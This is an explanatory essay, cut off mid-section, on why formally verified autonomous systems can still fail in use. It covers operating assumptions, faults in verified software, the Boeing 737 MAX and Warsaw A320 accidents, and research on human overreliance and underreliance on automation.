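# Why a verified autonomous system can still fail in use: human reliance, organisations, law and social context

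## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be verified, and to be trusted?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that decides how to reach a goal people give it, with limited human intervention. Driverless cars, delivery robots and many drones are examples. Because these systems move among people and can injure them, engineers verify them before release. Verification means showing, by proof, simulation or testing, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Some verified systems still cause accidents, and others stand idle because the people around them will not use them. This usually happens because the verification relied on assumptions about users, operators or surroundings that did not hold in practice.

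An autonomous system differs from an automatic one mainly in its surroundings. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for an IEEE working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) count a robot in an assembly plant as automated even when it performs complex tasks unattended. The plant strictly controls what the robot can meet, so engineers can predict everything it will do. Engineers cannot list in advance every cyclist, delivery van and set of roadworks that a driverless car will meet on a city street, so the car has to work out its own responses. Some machines fall between the two. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) treat a robot that plans its own path to a destination set by a remote operator as having some degree of autonomy.

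### From requirements to evidence

Verification starts with requirements. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers cannot check that figure directly, because collecting enough data would mean running an unverified fleet for years. Instead, they break it down into requirements for the sensors, the brakes and the control software, such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Even that short rule involves picking out a pedestrian in the sensor signal, choosing to brake, and braking. Other requirements begin in ordinary language and are hard to make precise. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible but without cutting in. Learner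 drivers pick up what this means through practice and correction, but a machine has to be given distances and speeds.

Next, engineers usually build a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that keeps the features the requirement depends on. They then choose a method and use it to produce the evidence.

Formal proof covers every possible run of the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to establish when a wheeled robot may safely speed up or turn among moving obstacles. Their condition is

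$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(v+V)\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *v* the robot's speed, *b* its braking power, *A* its greatest acceleration, *ε* the longest gap between two control decisions, and *V* the top speed of anything else that moves. On the right-hand side, the opening term is the robot's own braking distance. The middle term is the ground that an approaching person covers while the robot brakes, and the rest allows for the delay before the controller reacts. For one configuration of the robot, in a corridor with 1.25 metres to the nearest obstacle, the permitted speed is 1.48 metres per second if obstacles stand still and 0.77 if they may move at one metre per second. In a doorway with 0.25 metres to spare it falls from 0.61 to 0.12. The proof holds for infinitely many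 situations, but only for those in which nobody moves faster than *V*, and such operating assumptions are where proofs tend to give way in use.

In simulation, engineers run the control software many times in an artificial world. Simulation is cheap and lets them stage situations too dangerous to try on a street, but it covers only some of the possible situations. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) points out that the simulator also needs checking against measurements from physical tests. Road and field tests use the real machine among real people. They provide the most realistic evidence but also the scarcest, since time, money and the safety of volunteers limit their number. According to Mitsch and colleagues, testing and simulation can find faults but cannot show that none remain, while a proof can rule out faults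 in the model but cannot show that the model resembles the world.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) shows how far the three can diverge. In its experiment, a robot handed an object to a person and let go only when its sensors indicated that the person was looking the right way, pulling on the object and holding a hand in the right place. The first formal model gave a success rate of 100.0%, but in 100 trials with people, the handover worked 88 times. The gripper failed twice, the tracking system lost the object three times, and in seven trials the pressure sensor missed the pull because the person pulled more gently than others did.

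Putting the measured error rates into the formal model hardly changed its result, because the model let each sensor keep taking readings while the robot waited, so a correct reading soon replaced a wrong one. When the team limited each sensor to a single reading, the calculated success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding gripper faults and a software crash lowered it to 88.0%. The crash had occurred once in 500 simulated runs and never in the trials with people. The simulated success rate was 87.8%, but this close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tuned both the simulator and the formal model to the results of the trials. They learned more from the earlier disagreement, which showed that the first proof was mathematically correct but did not describe the real robot.

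### Verification, validation and certification

A small robot that carries linen and medicines around a hospital might have a specification that it must stop before it touches anyone. Verifying the robot means checking whether it does stop. The team can do this with a proof like the one above, thousands of simulated corridors and a few weeks of trials on an empty floor.

Validation is checking whether the specification is right for the people and the setting. Suppose the robot halts in a doorway as nurses come through with a patient on a bed. It has touched nobody and has met its specification, but it is in the way. Mitsch and colleagues recognise this problem. Passive safety, as roboticists call it, means that the robot never hits anything while it is moving, but it still allows the robot to stop where others cannot avoid running into it. They therefore also prove a stricter property, under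 which the robot leaves others room to brake. They could not have established by proof that this property was the one worth having, because that depended on thinking about who else uses the corridor.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority that the system may operate for a stated purpose. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations, using published standards as guidance. One candidate standard for the hospital robot is ISO 13482, an international standard on the safety of personal care robots. Certifiers can ask for verification evidence, but no existing tool can turn the written standards into a complete formal specification, and most of them barely cover autonomy or uncertainty. They often depend on engineers being able to list all hazards beforehand and on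 that list staying the same for the life of the system, which is doubtful in a busy hospital.

A system may satisfy any combination of the three. For example, a prototype may be well verified but not certified, and a certified product may be wrong for the ward that buys it. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), an ethnographic study of an autonomous delivery robot at a hospital, describes something close to the second case. Staff in the medical units resisted the robot, while staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the same robot part of their routine. A study of one hospital cannot show how common such a split is, but it does show that acceptance does not depend on the machine's design alone. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) still judged robots best suited to auxiliary and background roles, with wider use in patient care depending partly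 on how well designs fit clinical workflows.

### Where a system may drive, and who must watch the road

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the location. A shuttle's domain might be one campus, in daylight, when the road is dry. The verified result no longer applies outside that domain. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully defined domain, because without one nobody could specify the right behaviour. The term comes from the car industry, where roads make the surroundings fairly regular. Homes and hospitals vary in other ways, and Leahy and colleagues want engineers to develop an equivalent of the operational design domain for them.

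SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation in six levels according to how much the human still has to do. At Level 0 the human drives. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, which many ordinary cars offer, it does both while the driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away, but the driver must take over if the system requests it. Level 4 needs no driver inside its operational design domain, and Level 5 has no such limits. A higher level does not mean that the system drives better, and at Levels 2 and 3 safety still depends on the human doing their part.

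### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will serve their goals when they cannot be certain that it will. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on for a given task in a given setting. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the system or following its output.

People base trust on what they perceive, so they can trust a system too much or too little. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, in which trust depends on how able, well-meaning and honest the other party seems, and on how readily the person trusts in general. None of these necessarily reflects the facts about a machine. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and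 the first officer's mother. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, points out that the passenger list was irrelevant to regulators but might well have reassured the public.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out the case. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. For Russell Hardin, it involves believing that their interests include your own. A braking system has no goodwill, so on these accounts people merely rely on it. The objection is sound for trust in this sense. But researchers who study automation need only consider people's willingness to rely on a machine, because that affects how they use it, whether or not it should be called trust.

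People can also rely on a system without trusting it. A nurse whose hospital orders her to send medicines by robot relies on the robot whether or not she trusts it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that experiments often fail to separate trust from reliance. Researchers count how often people follow a system's output and use that count to measure both appropriate reliance and calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do.

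Crossing the system's trustworthiness with the user's attitude gives four cases.

| | The user trusts the system | The user distrusts the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | People use it where it works, and get the benefit | Underreliance: people ignore it or switch it off, and lose the benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | Overreliance: errors pass without a check | People hold back, and the faults do less harm |

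Verification can help to show which row a system belongs in, but it does not by itself move a user from one column to the other. A user may also land in the right cell by luck. Someone who trusts every machine will trust a good one, so trust researchers call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The grid also simplifies by treating trust and distrust as mutually exclusive. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, cite research in which trust and distrust of the same system coexist. They consider this reasonable, since a person may trust a system with the task it was built for and distrust it with anything else.

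### Does trustworthiness belong to the machine alone?

Abeywickrama and colleagues drew up their account after a workshop in September 2021 of a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. They name seven factors on which trustworthiness can depend:

- explainability, accountability and understandability to different users
- robustness in changing and uncertain surroundings
- assurance of design and operation through verification and validation
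- confidence that the system can adapt its functions as required
- security against attack
- governance and regulation of design and operation
- attention to ethics and human values in deployment and use

The list combines verification and validation in a single entry. Robustness, governance and users' understanding are separate factors, so a hospital robot with flawless obstacle avoidance could still fall short because nobody on the ward can tell what it is about to do. The list records what a group of specialists thought should count, but it does not weight the factors or measure how much each contributes.

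For *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and counted the words used for desirable properties. They sorted these words into eight categories, running from more objective to more subjective: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability (how easily a regulator can inspect and understand the system) and ethical behaviour. The categories broadly agree with the seven factors, but three researchers co-wrote both papers, so the agreement is not independent. Word counts also measure what researchers pay attention to, which may differ from what prevents harm.

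Chance and colleagues use broad categories but take a narrower view of trustworthiness itself, which they say results from an objective assessment of the system against appropriate standards. They acknowledge that a mismatch between users' trust and the system can have serious consequences, but leave the user's side to others. They also report Devitt's still narrower view that trustworthiness rests on reliability and accuracy, from which every other property derives. If trustworthiness belongs to the system in this way, a robot that nurses misunderstand can still be trustworthy, and the misunderstanding is a problem with the nurses' training.

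Tate, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, rejects that separation. He defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job and dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly, and that, paired with the people it is meant to work with, "will dependably be employed correctly". The last condition makes the user part of the definition. His example is a car that drives itself for hours and then suddenly needs its bored driver to take decisive action. He argues that such a car cannot be trustworthy because people are bad at monitoring a task they have no part in.

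The two views assign blame for the same crash differently. Suppose the car asks for help exactly as its specification requires and the driver reacts too late. If trustworthiness is a property of the car alone, the driver is at fault and the remedy is instruction or a penalty. Tate's definition implies that the car was never trustworthy, because its makers could have foreseen the lapse, and the remedy is a different design. The narrow view requires tests of the machine, which other laboratories can repeat and buyers can use to compare products. The wider view requires tests of the machine together with its users, and those results may no longer hold when, for example, a hospital changes its staffing. Methods for this wider verification are still only proposals, and a manufacturer can fairly object that it does not run the hospital. Even so, Tate's definition is the better guide to whether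 anyone will get hurt, because a driver's predictable lapse injures people as surely as a faulty brake does.

Neither view fully accounts for people who never use the system but are affected by its results. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using a program that estimates a person's future risk of illness. Independent agencies have certified the program against every relevant requirement. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk, even if it has never done so. This reason concerns the insurer, so further tests of the program, alone or with its operators, would not remove it.

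## How can a system meet its specification and still cause an accident?

Every verified result guarantees some property of a system only if certain operating assumptions hold. For the ground robot of Mitsch and colleagues, the assumptions include a top speed *V* for obstacles, and the guarantee is that the moving robot hits nothing. Suppose that a child runs down the corridor faster than *V* and the moving robot hits her. The accident does not refute the theorem, because one of its assumptions was false, and the engineers can truthfully say that their proof contains no error.

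Teams can make a difficult proof easier by assuming more. Engineers who cannot prove that a robot is safe among people who run may add the assumption that nobody runs. The theorem is then sound but holds only where nobody runs, and a buyer who is told just that the robot is "verified" cannot know this. Some assumptions are never written down. Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model an unknown feature of the surroundings.

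An accident can also happen when A holds. The guarantee may leave out something that matters, as it did for the hospital robot that blocked a doorway without touching anyone. Or the tool that checked the proof may be faulty, in which case the team wrongly believes it has a guarantee.

### How much a failed assumption adds to the risk

To find the accident rate in use, one has to count the hours in which A fails as well as those in which it holds:

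$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A)$$

Here P(A) is the share of operating hours in which the assumptions (A) hold, and P(harm | A) is the chance of harm in one of those hours. Verification provides evidence only about P(harm | A). In an invented example, the system causes harm in one hour in ten million when A holds, A fails in one hour in a thousand, and one in a hundred of those failed hours ends in harm.

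| | Share of hours | Chance of harm per hour | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0.999 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000999 |
| **A fails** | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| **All hours** | 1 | | about 0.0000101 |

The overall accident rate is one in about 99,000 hours, roughly a hundred times the verified rate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 0.1% of the time that the verification did not cover. Making the system ten times safer when A holds would reduce the overall rate by less than one per cent, whereas halving the time in which A fails would cut it almost by half.

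Engineers could also limit the damage when assumption A fails, for example by making the machine slow down whenever its sensors disagree. If only one in a million of the hours when A fails ended in harm, those failures would add one per cent to the verified rate. A false assumption may therefore be fairly harmless, and engineers have to find out which ones are dangerous.

Real systems depend on many assumptions. If there are ten, and each fails independently in one hour in a thousand, at least one fails in about one hour in a hundred. If the chance of harm when an assumption fails stays the same, the accident rate is then about a thousand times the verified rate. It is also doubtful that the assumptions fail independently, because a single storm can bring both a wet runway and a shifting wind. P(harm | not-A) is the hardest number to obtain, because before release nobody has watched the system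 operate in conditions its designers did not expect.

### Where the faults lie in verified software

Software gives the clearest evidence because a proof about a program has exact limits, so researchers can check whether each fault falls inside or outside them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes of distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data in step, so the service survives if one crashes. These three were not autonomous systems, but all had machine-checked proofs. The team read the code and tested it with a tool that produced faults real computers suffer, such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes.

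They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's server, for instance, was written to get a client's whole request in a single read from the network. Networks may deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose packets or deliver them twice. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply without the request that had prompted it.

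Another Verdi bug appeared in code generated from the proved program itself. When a machine that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory, a limited working area, and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use, so in effect it assumed that memory was unlimited.

Two of the remaining bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee it, and added a code comment saying so. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a programmer who expected the usual behaviour could have relied on a guarantee that did not exist.

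The last three bugs were in the verification tools. One build program stopped reading the prover's output too early, and if the prover crashed, the build program passed any code, even code that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bug in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. In four unverified systems in real use, 12 of 555 bugs sampled from a year of reports were protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers have checked by other techniques using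 the same resources. He is right that the study cannot show whether proof is worth the resources it takes, but his objection does not change where the bugs were found. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

An earlier study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, produced a similar result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

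One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a mathematical proof for much of its translation process but still produced wrong code in some cases. Six bugs were in its front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not cover. Two more arose because CompCert's model of a PowerPC processor placed no limit on the size of a certain number, although the real instruction has room for only 16 bits. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject a number that was too large. It did, so the gap in the model did no damage.

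Every other compiler also had bugs in its middle end, which rearranges a program to run faster. Yang and colleagues had found none there in CompCert after about six years of processor time. They had designed their tool to find middle-end bugs in particular, so this result is more convincing than a failure to find bugs elsewhere would be. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

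Both studies suggest that proof prevents faults in the parts it covers and that the remaining faults cluster where the proof's coverage ends. In the distributed systems, the components at fault were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing kit that Fonseca's team targeted at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Aircraft control software also depends on pilots, whose behaviour can't be checked by reading code.

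### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, in redesigned housings. During development, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aeroplane flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors reported an angle above a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

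Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both inquiries and reviewed how Boeing had assessed MCAS. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) draws on preliminary accident reports, so it does not settle every cause, but it details what Boeing assumed about pilots.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated that hazard "major", above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard was one with a remote probability that could reduce control or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. The rating mattered because it determined how strict the requirements for the equipment, procedures and training would be. Boeing based it on four assumptions, among others:

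- Pilots readily recognise a movement that they did not command, and can counter it with the normal controls without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

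Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever caused it, so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor or the other warnings such a sensor sets off. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess it again in a simulator and kept the rating.

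Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The captain's speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, which triggered alerts. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aeroplane's altitude and later its speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these inputs until the last few, which they only partly offset. The aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

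A different crew had flown the same aeroplane on its previous flight and had the same false reading and stick-shaker warning. They countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aeroplane was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

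Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same problem on 10 March 2019, when its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. The crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

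None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to give a failure rate, and investigators examined them because two had ended in disaster. But the NTSB offers an explanation that would apply to other crews. Competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or attend to the wrong thing first. French investigators had described a similar difficulty on Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A series of failure messages did not help its crew diagnose blocked speed probes.

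The simulator test therefore left out the most important condition. The false reading that triggered MCAS also triggered warnings that made MCAS harder to recognise, so the formula's assumption about pilots was most likely to fail on the flights where safety depended on it. Testing more pilots could not have revealed this, because the stabilizer moved without those warnings in the test.

### Who checked the assumptions

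Manufacturers and their suppliers carry out the safety assessments for US certification, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The FAA also authorises employees of large manufacturers to check compliance on its behalf, and such employees at Boeing did part of the certification work on the MAX. Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the design well, but the people who check an assumption may work alongside those who made it.

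Independent checkers might still have passed the four assumptions. The FAA allowed them in its guidance, and in its flight-test guide it told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve control forces. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models. According to the NTSB, the FAA and industry had already noted in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. Delegation may have made the problem harder to see, but the rules let manufacturers treat predictions about how pilots would behave as fact.

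In a letter to the FAA a week after its report, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other makers of large aircraft to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assumed pilots would respond promptly, and to redesign equipment, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, which the FAA would then write into its rules, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. The remaining recommendation was to notify foreign regulators.

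The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, with software that compares the two sensors and prevents MCAS from acting repeatedly on the same high reading. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a manufacturer. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. These changes deal with the aircraft and the people who check it, but manufacturers still have to test crews to find out whether they will respond as the designers expect.

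### How far the MAX counts as a verified system that failed

MCAS's designers specified that it should move the stabilizer when it received a reading above the threshold with the flaps retracted, and it did. On that narrow view, the system met its specification and the accidents happened because an assumption about people was false.

A strong objection to this view is that the fault was technical as well as human. An engineer who knew nothing about pilots could have criticised a design that let one faulty sensor repeatedly push the nose down. The aeroplane had a second sensor, and on all three flights the two disagreed by at least 20 degrees, so a simple comparison would have exposed the fault. In 2020 the FAA required that comparison, which amounts to admitting that the original design was inadequate.

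But the two faults were connected. Boeing rated the hazard as major because it expected pilots to respond promptly, and that rating set the standard the equipment had to meet. A more severe rating would have brought stricter requirements, under which a single sensor would have been hard to justify. The false assumption about pilots therefore left crews with a task they could not reliably perform and allowed a weak design to pass as adequate.

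The 737 MAX is therefore evidence that engineers cannot assess a machine separately from its operators when the machine's safety requirements depend on predictions about how those operators will behave. It is a poor example of a sound machine that people misused. Comparing the sensors would probably have prevented each crash, as would a crew that behaved as Boeing expected, but the sensor comparison was the only one of these that Boeing could build.

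### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died in the accident, which involved no broken sensor.

After landing, an airliner slows down with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in flight, so the A320's designers made both depend on evidence that the aeroplane was on the ground. The reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers would deploy only under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Airbus describes another event in which the engines' computers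 used a related method, determining from the compression of the landing gear whether the aeroplane was on the ground or in flight.

At Warsaw this evidence came late. The control tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the pilot followed the flight manual and flew faster than usual, then touched down so lightly that the computer did not register a landing. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes after the first contact and, when nothing happened, asked his colleague for help. The brakes had a separate condition, based on wheel speed, and took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

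The braking logic worked as specified throughout. Its designers had assumed that an aeroplane on the runway would soon put enough weight on both sides of its landing gear, but this one did not. The flight manual made that more likely by calling for extra speed, because a wing carries more of the aeroplane's weight at higher speed and leaves less on the wheels. Each rule made sense by itself, since extra speed protects an aeroplane against a sudden loss of wind and the landing-gear condition stops the spoilers from opening in the air.

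Still, the logic may not have been the main cause. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warned that without figures nobody can judge whether a computer's behaviour really mattered in an accident like this. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate. The aeroplane was moving at 154 knots over the ground when the left gear touched down, and at 72 knots when it left the runway. Since the energy that brakes must absorb grows with the square of speed, the same braking force over the same distance would have stopped an aeroplane that touched down at 136 knots, only 18 knots slower. The crew had approached about 20 knots above the recommended minimum, and the wind behind them added about 18 knots at touchdown. Water on the runway and worn tyres also weakened the braking.

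Either the excess speed or the tailwind alone was thus roughly enough to account for the overrun, while the delay used up 755 metres of runway. Warsaw is a clearer example than the MAX of equipment that worked as specified, but a weaker one of an accident caused by the specification. A less demanding test for "on the ground" would have let the spoilers open sooner, but it would also have made it easier for them to open in flight.

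## Why do people rely on automation too much or too little?

People who have watched a machine work correctly for weeks often fail to notice when it goes wrong and put it right. Many designers of autonomous systems assume that they will, which is a broader assumption than Boeing's about pilots in the first seconds after a fault. People also make the opposite mistake of switching off machines that work well. Researchers have studied both failures for more than forty years, at first mostly in aviation and process control. The job that automation leaves for people to do explains much of both.

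### The job that is left over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators in process industries who watch an automatic controller and take over when it fails. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually including emergencies.

Skill at these tasks fades without practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may overshoot too, and may then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills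 their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would never acquire. Researchers now raise the same worry about doctors who use diagnostic software.

Manual skills take time to fade. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had volunteers perform three simulated flight tasks manually for ten minutes, hand one of them to the computer for ten minutes, and then take it back. They found no significant loss on the return to manual control. Bainbridge's argument is about months and years, which an experiment this short cannot test.

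Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing before taking control. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has to act before getting that feel.

Watching is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments of the 1940s and 1950s that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. When failures are rarer, operators have even less to see. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Having operators keep a written log does not help much either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

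Checking is harder still if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people do. A supervisor cannot follow its reasoning in real time when it weighs more factors than a person can, and weighs them faster. The supervisor can only assess whether a decision looks acceptable, using the same human judgement that the designers considered inadequate for the task.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It concludes, counterintuitively, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training. It also describes an early case of underreliance, in which managers at one plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge linked this to how much skill matters to the people who have it, and described supervising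 a machine as very boring but very responsible work.

### Misuse, disuse and the price of checking

In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley gave these problems names that researchers still use. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance and "disuse" is underreliance. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people who work with it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may result from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

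Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, which means relying on automation too little. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 10,000 coincides with a fault, a million checks will include 100 faults. The alarm will catch 99 of them and sound falsely about 9,999 times, so roughly one alarm in a hundred will be real. An operator who has answered dozens of false alarms has good reason to stop hurrying. Designers usually accept many false alarms because they expect a missed fault to do more harm. However, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm outperformed a person alone only when false alarms were relatively infrequent.

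Overreliance can begin with a sensible decision not to check. Suppose that checking a result takes one minute and always exposes an error, and that an undetected error wastes an hour. If one result in 20 is wrong, each check prevents an average loss of three minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, it prevents an average loss of 18 seconds, so checking takes more time than it saves. This calculation fails if the person misjudges the error rate, or if the error harms somebody else, such as a patient or a pedestrian. Many people never make the calculation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may accept a system's output without proper checks when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

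Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explained both excessive and insufficient reliance mainly in terms of trust. In their account, beliefs about a system produce trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own ability also affect reliance.

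They described resolution and specificity as well as calibration, the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a nurse trusts a delivery robot equally in empty and crowded corridors, but the robot copes much worse with crowds, the nurse's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. For example, the nurse might trust the robot to find the ward but not to use the lift.

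Lee and See illustrated overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. They illustrated too little trust with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

### Two experiments on overreliance

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simulated flight. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while the computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the computer missed.

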